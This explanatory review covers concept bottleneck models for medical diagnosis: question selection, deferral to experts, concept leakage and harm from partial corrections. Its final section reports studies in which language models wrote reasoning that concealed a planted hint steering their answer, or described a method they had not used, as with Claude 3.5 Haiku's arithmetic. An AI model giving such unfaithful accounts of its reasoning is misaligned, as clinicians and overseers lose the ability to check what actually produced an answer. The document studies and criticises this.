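Imagine drawing two past cases at random. The pair is unresolved if both cases match the findings so far but have different diagnoses. Each new finding separates some of these pairs, and ReCAP picks the concept that should leave the fewest. For each candidate, one small network predicts how likely the concept predictor is to answer "present", "absent" or "too uncertain to say". Another predicts the diagnosis after each answer. ReCAP then calculates how mixed the diagnoses would still be:

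G = 1 − (sum of the squared probabilities of the diagnoses)

and chooses the concept with the smallest value of:

sum over answers of P(answer)³ × G after that answer

The probability is cubed because it counts once for the chance of getting that answer and once for each case in the pair, since both must match it.

Suppose half of all lesions are melanomas. Half of the lesions have an irregular border, and the chance of melanoma is 90% with it and 10% without it. G is 0.18 in both cases, so the total is 2 × 0.5³ × 0.18 = 0.045. A second finding proves melanoma but appears in only 10% of lesions. When it is absent, the chance of melanoma is 44% and G is 0.49, so the total is 0.9³ × 0.49 = 0.36. ReCAP would query the border, which has the lower total.

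Once it has a diagnosis, ReCAP removes findings that barely affect the result from its explanation. On average across five medical image datasets, its explanations contained 2.02 concepts, compared with 4.71 for Generative IP, the earlier method with the most reliable explanations. Its diagnoses were also slightly more accurate, at 85.8% compared with 83.8%. Among correct diagnoses, the share that relied on at least one wrong concept fell from 27.1% to 9.6%.

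The figure of 2.02 is the length of the explanation after pruning, so it understates the number of questions. On knee X-rays, ReCAP consulted 5.36 concepts on average and kept 2.86. A radiologist supplying the answers would have to give all 5.36, because ReCAP needs the answers to determine which ones can be dropped.

Shorter explanations also have fewer chances to contain a mistake, which accounts for some of the gain in reliability, but probably not all of it. On images of blood cells, more than 90% of ReCAP's explanations were free of wrong concepts even when the researchers set the length at values up to ten concepts, while the other methods generally got worse as explanations grew. Two earlier methods that avoid or penalize uncertain concepts were less reliable than Generative IP, which ignores uncertainty. This is another reason to doubt that a model's uncertainty is a good guide to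 its mistakes.

ReCAP's advantage depends on how the findings interact. In a simulation where two findings were informative only as a pair, ReCAP found the pair and reached 80% accuracy with two questions. A simpler rule, which picked the most informative single finding each time, needed several more questions. The simpler rule did better when the researchers weakened or removed the link between the two findings.

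### One fixed order for every case

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the concepts in a single order before training, and every case follows it. The first concept is the one that carries the most information about the label. Each later concept is the one with the highest value of:

information about the label − average overlap with the concepts already chosen

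For a robin, "red breast" and "red chest" are both informative, but once the first is on the list, the second adds almost nothing, so the method might add beak shape instead. The model learns to predict from the first 8 concepts, the first 16, the first 32 and so on. A person checks the smallest group first and moves on to the next only if the prediction is still wrong.

The paper's main claim is that the expected number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Doubling the vocabulary would then add a fixed number of checks instead of doubling them. But this holds only if the need for further checking falls off quickly enough. Let r be the factor by which the groups grow and γ the factor by which the chance of stopping at a given group shrinks from one group to the next. The paper's theorem gives three cases:

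- If γ is below 1/r, the expected number of checks stays roughly constant.
- If γ equals 1/r, it grows with the logarithm of K, the number of concepts.
- If γ is above 1/r, it grows as K to the power 1 + log_r γ.

For groups that double in size, the logarithmic result requires γ to be 0.5. Chen and colleagues estimated it at 0.9636 on the bird photographs. If that figure refers to doubling groups, the exponent is about 0.95, and the number of checks grows almost in proportion to the number of concepts, which is the problem the method was meant to solve. If it instead describes the decline from one concept to the next, the number of checks grows much more slowly. The ordering may still save work in practice, but this estimate doesn't establish the logarithmic result.

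A more basic problem is that the stopping rule requires knowing the right answer. Chen and colleagues had labels to check when a prediction had become right, but a clinician who already knew the right diagnosis would have little use for the model. Chen and colleagues also tested only on non-medical images, such as birds and faces.

### Letting one correction update the others

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, setting white lines to "present" does not change the estimates for grey patterns and blood vessels. This wastes information if the findings tend to occur together. Suppose 80% of lesions like this one that have white lines also have unusual blood vessels. Once the clinician confirms the lines, the model could raise c, its estimate for blood vessels, from 0.5 to 0.8. The score would then be 2.1 instead of 1.8, and the probability 0.89 instead of 0.86, without asking the clinician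 about blood vessels.

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) cites several methods that pass corrections on in this way. Some learn which concepts vary together, and others arrange them in a graph of causes and effects. Either way, as Chen and colleagues point out, the model has to keep its whole vocabulary active, so it can't drop the concepts at the end of the list to save effort.

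If the clinician is wrong about the white lines, the model will now be wrong about the blood vessels as well. The updates also depend on the links between concepts being accurate, and a link may reflect the habits of one clinic more than the disease. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary concept models ignore the causal mechanisms behind their data, and that this limits how well they work on data unlike the training set.

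In a causal graph, though, a clinician's correction should change the model's estimates of causes as well as effects, because she has learned something about the lesion without changing it. Her correction is like a nurse's discovery that the thermometer was wrong and the patient never had a fever, which makes infection less likely. It is different from giving a drug that lowers the fever, which doesn't show that the infection has gone.

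### Asking an expert who can be wrong

All these methods treat the answer as true. Pugnana and colleagues drop that assumption. Their model, the deferring CBM, learns from past answers when an expert is more likely to be right than the model is. For each concept, and for the final decision, it either answers or defers to the expert. Training tries to minimize the total of these costs:

cost of answering = 1 if the model is wrong, 0 if it is right

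cost of deferring = λ + (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if the expert is right)

Here λ is the price of the expert's time. The cheapest policy is to defer whenever:

P(expert is right) − P(model is right) > λ

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about white lines in an image and the dermatologist has an 80% chance. If λ is 0.05, the expected loss is 0.25 for deferring and 0.30 for answering, so the model defers. If λ is 0.15, the expected loss for deferring rises to 0.35, so the model answers.

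A computer can't minimize these losses directly because they jump between 0 and 1 instead of changing smoothly. Pugnana and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute. They give each concept predictor a third possible output, "defer", alongside "present" and "absent". The substitute rewards the predictor for the right answer and also for deferring on training cases that the expert got right. The researchers prove that minimizing the substitute also minimizes the original losses, as long as the predictors for different concepts train separately and share no parameters.

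The method needs training data that records the expert's own answers next to the true ones, so merged labels won't do.

The clearest test used artificial data and simulated experts who gave the right concept value 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. The table shows the results when asking an expert carried no penalty (λ = 0) and the model always made the final decision itself.

| Expert's accuracy on concepts | Concepts deferred | Concept accuracy | Accuracy of the final decision |
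|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | 0% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 60% | 3% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 58% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The model learned almost never to defer to the worst expert. The expert who was right 80% of the time was less accurate overall than the model, but still raised concept accuracy from 0.85 to 0.88, because the model deferred where it was likely to be wrong. This is the best evidence that the method works as intended. But the more accurate concept predictions did not improve the final decision. The test set had only 200 examples, so a difference of 0.01 is two cases and means little.

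The bird photographs gave a similar result. Pugnana and colleagues generated fallible answers from the annotators' recorded confidence and found no advantage in letting the model defer on concepts. Final accuracy came close to 100% when the penalty for deferring was low, but only because the model passed nearly every final decision to a simulated expert who was always right.

A photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass shows the mechanism at its best. The model deferred on five of its 112 concepts, including some for body parts that were hard to see. The simulated person got some of them wrong, but the answers were still good enough to correct the identification.

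Deferring the final decision to a person is useful when the concepts don't hold enough information to make it. On a set of everyday images, the concepts could not separate deer from cats, so correcting them would not have helped. With no penalty for deferring, the model passed about 18% of final decisions to a person, and together they reached 98.4% accuracy. When the penalty, λ, was 0.5, the model stopped deferring and accuracy was 82.9%.

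These experiments assume that experts' accuracy stays the same when the model passes them a question. But clinicians who see the model's prediction first may follow it, and those who get only the hardest questions may be less accurate than usual. Pugnana and colleagues also apply the same penalty for asking the expert about a concept as for asking for a diagnosis, although they expect a concept to be easier to supply. *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adds a third option to leaving a case to the model or to the expert, which is to have them decide it together.

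### How much correction helps when the corrections are always right

In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) tested oracle corrections on three kinds of cancer imaging. They trained their models with concept labels for only 10% of patients, then used the stored labels to correct every concept the model had got wrong, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

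| Task | Concept detection before correction | Diagnosis before correction | Diagnosis after correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.741 | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.011 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.787 | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.034 |
| Lung nodules | 0.642 | 0.764 | 0.903 | 0.139 |

Correcting every wrong concept barely improved the model's diagnosis of breast masses. The model detected those concepts only moderately well, so there were plenty of mistakes to correct, but they evidently caused few of its diagnostic errors.

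The lung result looks much better, partly because the model was worst at detecting those concepts. It also benefits from how the dataset was labeled, because the "diagnosis" is the radiologists' median rating of how malignant a nodule looked, and six of the seven concepts, such as spiculation, are median ratings too. Correcting the concepts therefore gave the model more of the radiologists' opinions to use in predicting another of their opinions. The gain might be smaller if the diagnosis had come from a biopsy.

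Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis*, tested corrections on skin images from a source the model had not seen in training. Accuracy rose from 73.9% with no corrections to 75.6% with one, 78.2% with seven and 82.8% with 18. The first correction added 1.7 points and the other 17 added an average of about 0.4 each, so a busy dermatologist would have good reason to stop early. It's unclear where all the corrected values came from, because the paper's summary lists only five concepts for this dataset.

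Wu and colleagues also inserted wrong values on purpose. Accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points, and by only 1.7 with all 18 values wrong. Such small drops suggest that the diagnosis depends largely on something other than these 18 values, perhaps on concepts that nobody changed. The researchers nevertheless take the response to right and wrong values as proof that the diagnosis depends on the concepts.

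In both studies the corrections came from stored labels, and no clinician took part. Ma and Gilhuijs call theirs an oracle analysis because the wrong concepts were identified in advance. A radiologist would have to find the mistakes herself, among up to 18 indicators for a single breast mass. Neither study measured how many she would catch, how long it would take, or how often she would change a value that was already right.

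The expert might also be unable to give the stored answer, however carefully she looked. In some of Pugnana and colleagues' bird photographs, the belly colour or upper tail isn't visible, and the simulated person gave the wrong value for it. An oracle would still supply the stored value. When Pugnana and colleagues made their simulated expert wrong about one concept in five, the final decision no longer improved.

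## Why can a true correction make the decision worse?

An expert's wrong answer can obviously mislead a model, but a right answer can do so too. The simplest case is a model with two mistakes that happen to cancel out. Suppose it scores melanoma from grey patterns (a) and white lines (b):

score = −1 + 3a + 3b

The lesion is a melanoma with grey patterns and no white lines. The model gets both findings wrong, but its score is the same as it would be with the true values.

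| Clinician corrects | a | b | Score | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| White lines only | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Grey patterns only | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

A clinician who corrects only the model's mistaken detection of white lines removes its one piece of evidence for melanoma, and the diagnosis changes to harmless. Her correction is true and the model's weights are sensible, but the diagnosis gets worse because she leaves the model's other errors uncorrected, as busy clinicians usually will. In other models, even correcting every concept can make the decision worse.

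### Information hidden in the concept values

Most concept bottleneck models pass on a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no, which makes leakage possible. Suppose that when white lines are present, a model gives them a value of 0.95 in melanomas and 0.75 in harmless moles. Anyone checking the concept would accept both values. But during training, f can learn to treat 0.95 as a sign of melanoma and 0.75 as a sign of a harmless mole. If a clinician confirms the white lines, she sets the value to 1 in both cases, which removes the difference. The model may then diagnose melanoma in a harmless mole that it had previously diagnosed correctly.

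Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leaked information about other concepts from leaked information about the diagnosis itself, as in this example. Mutual information, I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A concept leaks information about the diagnosis when:

I(model's concept value; diagnosis) > I(true concept value; diagnosis)

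Restricting the model to yes-or-no values doesn't solve the problem, because it can still mark a concept as present whenever that helps the diagnosis. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) scored leakage in models trained on bird photographs. A model with yes-or-no concepts scored 4.3, about as badly as one with probabilities (4.7).

Leakage is hard to isolate in real data, where concept labels contain mistakes and nobody knows the exact rule that links them to the answer. The synthetic benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* avoid both problems by using cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. Each robot has nine body-part labels, each yes or no, and the researchers choose the formula that determines the robot's type from them. They can therefore remove a concept or mislabel it and see exactly what changes.

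In one test, the researchers used a label-free CBM, a variant that learns its concepts from labels made by software instead of people. It classified 71.9% of robots correctly before any correction and only 53.6% after they corrected every concept. They then rounded the model's original concept values to yes or no, without changing any of its answers. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model must have depended on the decimals, which any correction removes. When the researchers trained a standard CBM on the concepts from the true formula, with accurate labels, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%.

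### A missing concept and a side channel

Leakage is more likely when the concept set is incomplete, because the concepts alone can't produce a good answer. The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat, and whether they are pointed or flat affects the robot's type. One training set and its concept list included only six of these shapes. The other four shapes appeared on 40% of the test robots. For these robots, the true value of every foot concept is "absent", so correcting the concepts can't indicate whether the foot is pointed or flat. With every concept corrected, the standard CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

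Developers often respond by adding a side channel, a set of unnamed values that go from the image straight to f. This can make the model much more accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes bird classifiers trained on 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model with almost no leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while one with 500 unnamed values identified 73.3%.

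But a side channel may store its information in a form that makes sense only alongside the model's own concept values. Suppose a lesion's true risk score is 1 point for white lines plus 3 points for a blue-white veil, and the veil is not on the concept list. The side channel could hold the veil's value directly, or it could hold only whether the values for white lines and the veil match. In the second case, f can work out the veil's value by combining that information with the model's value for white lines.

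Suppose a lesion has white lines and no veil, so its true score is 1. The model misses the lines and gives both concepts a value of 0, and the side channel holds "same". The model predicts 0, which is off by 1. When the clinician corrects white lines to 1, the side channel still holds "same", so f treats the veil as present too and the prediction becomes 4, which is off by 3. Ordinary training doesn't discourage this code, because during training f always receives the side channel with the model's original concept values.

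### Intervention harm

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, used a construction like this one to prove a theorem. They first define intervention harm. For any set S of concepts:

harm(S) = average loss after correcting the concepts in S − average loss with no corrections

The side channel stays fixed throughout. Loss measures prediction error, often as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Verghese and colleagues call the result full or endpoint harm if S contains every concept, and partial harm if it contains only some of them.

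In the opening example, correcting only the white lines raises the loss from 0.13 to 1.31, while correcting both findings leaves it at 0.13. The definition of a safe correction averages over all patients, so a correction can count as safe even if it makes the decision worse for some of them.

The theorem concerns two conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed for harmless, or "benign", leakage:

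- **Sufficiency:** the side channel holds everything the image reveals about the diagnosis beyond what the true concepts reveal.
- **Localisation:** whatever a concept adds to the diagnosis is in that concept's own value and not spread across the side channel.

Let Y be the diagnosis, X the image, C the true concepts, Ĉ the model's concept values and Z the side channel. The bar means "given", and −i means every concept except concept i. The conditions are then:

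sufficiency: I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, come as close to sufficiency as anyone likes, and still suffer any amount of harm from a true correction. In the veil example, let p be the chance that the model is wrong about white lines, and let the veil be worth w points instead of 3. The average squared error is p before correction and w²p afterwards, so:

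harm = (w² − 1) × p

With p = 0.1 and w = 3, the error rises from 0.1 to 0.9. When p is small, the harm is large only if w is enormous, which also widens the range of scores the model must predict. Relative to that range, the harm shrinks as the concept predictions improve, so "any amount" sounds worse than it is. More worryingly, the correction increases the error in every case where the model had the concept wrong.

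The theorem is consistent with the position of Espinosa Zarlenga, who is one of its authors. The earlier paper had already said that properties of the concept values can't guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on how f uses those values.

### Training a model to accept corrections

To fix this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an endpoint loss to the training objective. This is the model's loss when every concept has its true value, so f has to learn to work with corrected concepts. In tests on bird images, several leaky models that had barely responded to corrections began to improve when corrected.

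The endpoint loss puts no direct limit on what happens when someone corrects three concepts out of 50. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss:

monotonic loss = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

During training, the computer corrects a random number of concepts in random order, then corrects one more. The penalty is zero if that last correction helps or changes nothing. The penalty can alter the side channel and f but not the concept predictions, so the model can't lower it by changing what it predicts about the image.

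The researchers tested this on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, correcting each set in 512 random orders. With ordinary training, the average endpoint harm was 0.0198. The endpoint loss lowered it to −0.0019, so correcting all 50 concepts now helped slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss still rose above its starting value at some point. Adding the monotonic loss reduced this to 51.4% and cut the average peak harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. It barely changed accuracy before correction, which went from 78.2% to 78.1%.

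Harmful stages were therefore common, but the harm was small. In a related experiment on the same birds, the average loss before any correction was about 0.74, so a peak of 0.0054 is less than 1% of that. Because 0.0054 is an average, it could still include a few images where the damage was serious.

Corrections also tended to do more harm when the concept set left more of the answer unexplained. Verghese and colleagues think this is because a correction changes the concepts but not the side channel, so f receives a combination that was not in its training data. This can also happen with a complete set, if someone corrects one finding but not a closely related one.

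### Less harm can mean less help

Lai and colleagues object that a model can reduce its harm score without handling corrections any better. A model that ignores its users completely has no intervention harm at all. They therefore split the effect of corrections into two parts:

harm = average of the increases in loss, counting decreases as zero

useful gain = average of the decreases in loss, counting increases as zero

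loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

Suppose four corrections change a model's loss by −0.6, −0.2, +0.3 and +0.1. The increases total 0.4, so the average harm per correction is 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1. The decreases total 0.8, so the average useful gain is 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2. If another model responds half as strongly to each correction, its harm falls to 0.05, but its useful gain also falls to 0.1.

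Corrections can also look less harmful when a model starts out badly. Suppose two models both have an average loss of 0.50 after correction. If the first started at 0.45 and the second at 0.60, the loss rose by 0.05 in the first and fell by 0.10 in the second. By Verghese and colleagues' definition, the corrections were harmful in the first model, which started out better.

Lai and colleagues applied this correction audit to breast ultrasound, using the six descriptor fields that two blinded readers had labelled. They compared two ways of training a model on corrected cases. Mean-case training minimizes the average loss over the possible sets of corrections to an image, while worst-case training minimizes the loss for the set that gives the worst result. They measured both models' responses from the mean-case model's prediction, so a worse starting prediction couldn't explain any difference.

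Seven combinations of training data, each tested on three sources, gave 21 comparisons. Worst-case training reduced harm in all 21, but each time it reduced useful gain by more, so the loss after correction was higher. The table shows the three comparisons where the researchers trained and tested on the same single source.

| Source of images | Harm removed | Useful gain lost | Rise in loss after correction |
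|---|---|---|---|
| Private hospital set | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| BUSI647 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.039 | 0.073 | 0.034 |

In another test, the researchers chose between models by harm alone and then corrected two fields per case. The corrections fixed fewer wrong diagnoses in the models chosen for lower harm than in those chosen for lower loss, a difference of between 0.7 and 3.4 percentage points of all cases.

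The 21 comparisons provide less evidence than 21 independent ones would, because they reuse the same three sources and many of the same models. On a reserved set of 146 cases, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The models also detected the concepts poorly, and worst-case training made results worse overall only where detection was poor. In one comparison, starting from the worst-case model's prediction instead reversed the result. Still, the study shows that the harm from corrections can fall while their benefit falls by more.

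Lai and colleagues also reran the bird experiment. The monotonic loss again reduced harm in all 80 concept sets, but the models' average loss was higher in all 80, both before and after correction, by about 0.011 (or 0.005 after adjusting the models' confidence). Almost all of this gap existed before any correction. The researchers then shrank the response to corrections of models trained with the endpoint loss alone, typically to 13% of its original size. These models matched the peak harm of those trained with the monotonic loss and had a lower loss throughout. However, the models trained with the monotonic loss had fewer orders with a harmful stage, 45% compared with 61%, so the penalty did more than weaken the response.

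These differences on birds are as small as the harms that the penalty removes, and much of the increase in loss after partial correction seems to come from giving the penalty too much weight. At 1% and 3% of the original weight, the penalty achieved 10% and 28% of the harm reduction without raising that loss. Lai and colleagues also tried training directly on partly corrected cases with no penalty for harm, which lowered the loss after partial correction but never lowered harm. Training this way is probably better for a developer who cares mainly about the final diagnosis.

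### Is some leakage worth having?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The bird model with 500 unnamed values and a strong endpoint loss supports this. It was much more accurate than the leak-free model and detected the concepts almost as well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.937 compared with 0.939.

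The two models also seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five values with the largest weights in each model. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two leak-free models trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the endpoint loss, they shared only 2.0. But this comparison covers only the top five. Hundreds of small weights on unnamed values could together outweigh the named concepts, and the accuracy gain shows that the unnamed values matter a lot.

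Critics say that leakage prevents a user from reconstructing how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concept set is incomplete. This reply is less convincing, because a leak-free model's decision follows entirely from its listed concepts, and a clinician can trace it even when it is wrong. If the model has a side channel, she may agree with every concept and still not know why it diagnosed melanoma.

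Galliamov and colleagues take the opposite approach and train models to keep less information about the image in their concept values. On birds, this cut one standard model's leakage score from 4.7 to 2.0 and raised its accuracy from 70.8% to about 72.7%. Accuracy also rose steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts, whereas the accuracy of the same model without this training fell partway through. That experiment used the full bird vocabulary, which is complete by construction, so accurate predictions didn't require extra information. When the researchers removed the most informative half of the concepts, the leakage score rose to about 13 even with the new training. This helps reconcile the two positions, since leakage is mostly harmful when the concepts are complete but can improve accuracy when they aren't.

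Leaked information can make corrections much less effective on inputs unlike the training data, as those from a new hospital may be. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. Their alternative, MixCEM, separates the part of each concept's representation that matches the concept from the leaked information.

### What to measure before offering a correction control

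Developers can start with the robot researchers' test, which replaces each concept value with the model's own rounded answer. The test requires no expert. If accuracy drops, even a clinician who agrees with the model will make its decisions worse. Measuring leakage directly is harder, because researchers can only estimate the mutual information when concept values are complex. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses artificial data in which researchers can control the amount of leakage.

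The next step is to correct some of the concepts and report the loss before and after, along with harm and useful gain. Lai and colleagues' comparison with a simple shrunken response is also worth copying, because it shows whether a special training method does more than make the model less responsive. The corrections should resemble those clinicians would make. Verghese and colleagues corrected concepts in random orders and acknowledge that real users will follow their own policy. For example, a radiologist might always check the margin first, and a model that is safe on average across random orders could be unsafe for that one.

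Developers should repeat these tests after any expert edit to the model, because an edit can make later corrections less useful. In the robot benchmark, the researchers imposed a plausible-looking rule that having knees could not count against one of the robot types. The concept detector recognized knees no better than chance, so ignoring them made the model more accurate before correction. But knees mattered in the true formula and were the concept that most often needed correcting. With the rule, correcting every concept added only 1 to 2 percentage points to accuracy, compared with about 8 without it.

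The corrector's mistakes also affect how much corrections help. *Measuring What Matters* compared a simulated expert and a language model that each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The simulated expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought. The language model's achieved only 11%, because its errors were concentrated on the knees. An expert's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful their corrections will be. Developers need to know how accurate experts are on the concepts the model gets wrong.

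Finally, developers should count the work that checking takes. In a second benchmark in *Measuring What Matters*, models decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The model passes uncertain boards to a person, who checks some of the concepts so that the model can try again. For three of the four designs tested, between 38% and 49% of those boards stayed undecided even after the person had checked all 27 concepts and so already knew whether the board was valid.

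## What can experts check when a language model writes the reasoning?

Unlike a basic concept bottleneck model, a language model doesn't have to base its answer on the reasoning it shows. An expert can therefore agree with every sentence and still not know what produced the answer.

How much she can check depends on the form of the reasoning.

| What the expert sees | What she can confirm | What stays open |
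|---|---|---|
| Free text | The statements are true and the argument makes sense | Whether the argument had any effect on the answer |
| Statements tied to a clinical vocabulary or knowledge graph | Each finding is present, or each link is medically correct | Whether the answer depended on those findings or links |
| Formal rules that a separate program runs | Each rule matches its source, and the program's conclusion follows from the rules | Whether the program received the right facts, and whether the rules cover the case |

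### What a reader can see in free text

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before its final answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, classified 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 made central claims that hold only if the chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer.

Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they led to it, though it doesn't have to list every internal calculation. They set four criteria: the individual steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on the written reasoning, the reasoning leaves out no important cause, and the steps are sound. A clinician who reads only the text can directly judge only whether the steps are sound.

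Their example is a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, whose perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. A model might miscalculate the longest side as 16, then use 13 in the final sum without comment. A careful reader can tell that the written steps aren't how the model got the right answer, because they contradict each other.

Outside influence on the answer is harder to spot. If someone adds a false hint to the question, the model may adopt the hinted answer and write an argument for it. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such a hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. To detect the influence, a researcher has to ask the question with and without the hint and compare the answers.

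Some shortcuts don't appear in the written reasoning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it partly used memorized patterns for sums of roughly that size, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one. The answer was right and the description was sensible, so researchers could only find the mismatch by examining the model's internals. Similarly, a medical model could recognize a textbook case and then write out a proper differential diagnosis that it hadn't used to reach its answer.

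In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers by three commercial models to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians found clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and urgency, while the lay people rated all three about equally. Expertise helped people judge the content of the answers by reading them, but finding out where an answer came from takes an experiment.

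### Changing the evidence to see what happens

Afolabi and colleagues ran several such experiments on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In the first, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

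This is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it sounds, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a doctor would often give the same answer with one clue missing. Overall, the removals lowered the models' accuracy by one to five percentage points. Afolabi and colleagues report that removals helped more often than they harmed, but they compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to begin with.

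The researchers' experiment with hints is more worrying. When they added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' reasoning almost never did. A clinician who saw only the reasoning would have read a medical argument for a wrong answer, usually with no sign of the hint. A referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis might have a similar effect, though the study didn't test this.

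In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in medical questions. They swapped "mild" and "severe", changed a reported symptom to an absent one, or altered the patient's age or sex. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same drug.

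Across 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could examine, the reasoning omitted the new detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, because two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions agreed in 98.5% of cases that the edit had not clearly made the original answer wrong. The reasoning mentioned the new detail only 10.5% of the time, which is more telling than the unchanged answers. Some of those omissions may be harmless, since a patient's exact age doesn't matter to every question.

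Xu and colleagues also cut the reasoning short, deleted a step or replaced a decisive word, then had the model continue from there. Across 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. Nine of the models also did about as well, at the median, when they answered without written reasoning.

The researchers call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, because decorative reasoning might still be medically correct and help a reader check the answer. However, a model that continues from damaged reasoning still has the question and can solve it again, so the result shows that the text wasn't necessary, not that the model ignored it. The tests also used multiple-choice questions and mostly small models. Barez and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may contribute more to the answer on harder problems,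 which a model can't easily solve without it.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, so measuring faithfulness requires changing something and observing the result. Hospitals therefore can't solve this problem by giving reviewers a better checklist.

### Tying the reasoning to a clinical vocabulary

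Developers can limit what the text may contain, which at least makes each statement easier to check. In *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026), one model predicts whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and a language model explains the prediction. The language model receives the patient's notes, terms from the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT, and estimates of how much each measurement contributed to the prediction. A clinician can check the explanation against the patient's record. But the language model didn't make the prediction, so its account of what caused the prediction can be no more reliable than the estimates it received.

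Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NeRD*, have a single model write the reasoning and the diagnosis. They prepared its training text in four steps:

1. A concept-based model learns simple rules from labelled skin images, such as "finding A is present and finding B is absent".
2. For each training image, the computer keeps the rules that point to the known diagnosis and hold for that image.
3. It removes repetition and irrelevant alternatives. If a rule requires exudate or erythema and the image shows only erythema, the text will mention only erythema.
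4. A template lists the findings that are present, then the relevant absent ones, then the diagnosis.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, on the results. The trained model writes the reasoning itself, and no program runs the rules. The rules therefore influence which findings the model mentions but don't force the diagnosis to follow from those findings.

The fixed vocabulary does let researchers count mistakes. On Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion images labelled for melanoma, the model's reasoning included about six findings per image. Of its statements about these findings, 76.8% matched the stored labels, so each explanation contained more than one wrong statement on average.

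Yang and colleagues then tested corrections on images where both the diagnosis and at least one stated finding were wrong. They replaced every wrong statement with the stored label, put the corrected reasoning into the prompt and had the model diagnose again. For comparison, they corrected an ordinary concept bottleneck model in the same way. The diagnosis counts in the table are calculated from the reported accuracies on 395 test images.

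| | NeRD | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses before correction | 76 | 83 |
| Cases corrected | 73 | 82 |
| Average corrections per case | 2.26 | 6.56 |
| Diagnoses put right | 20 | 16 |
| Accuracy before and after | 80.76%, 85.82% | 78.99%, 83.04% |

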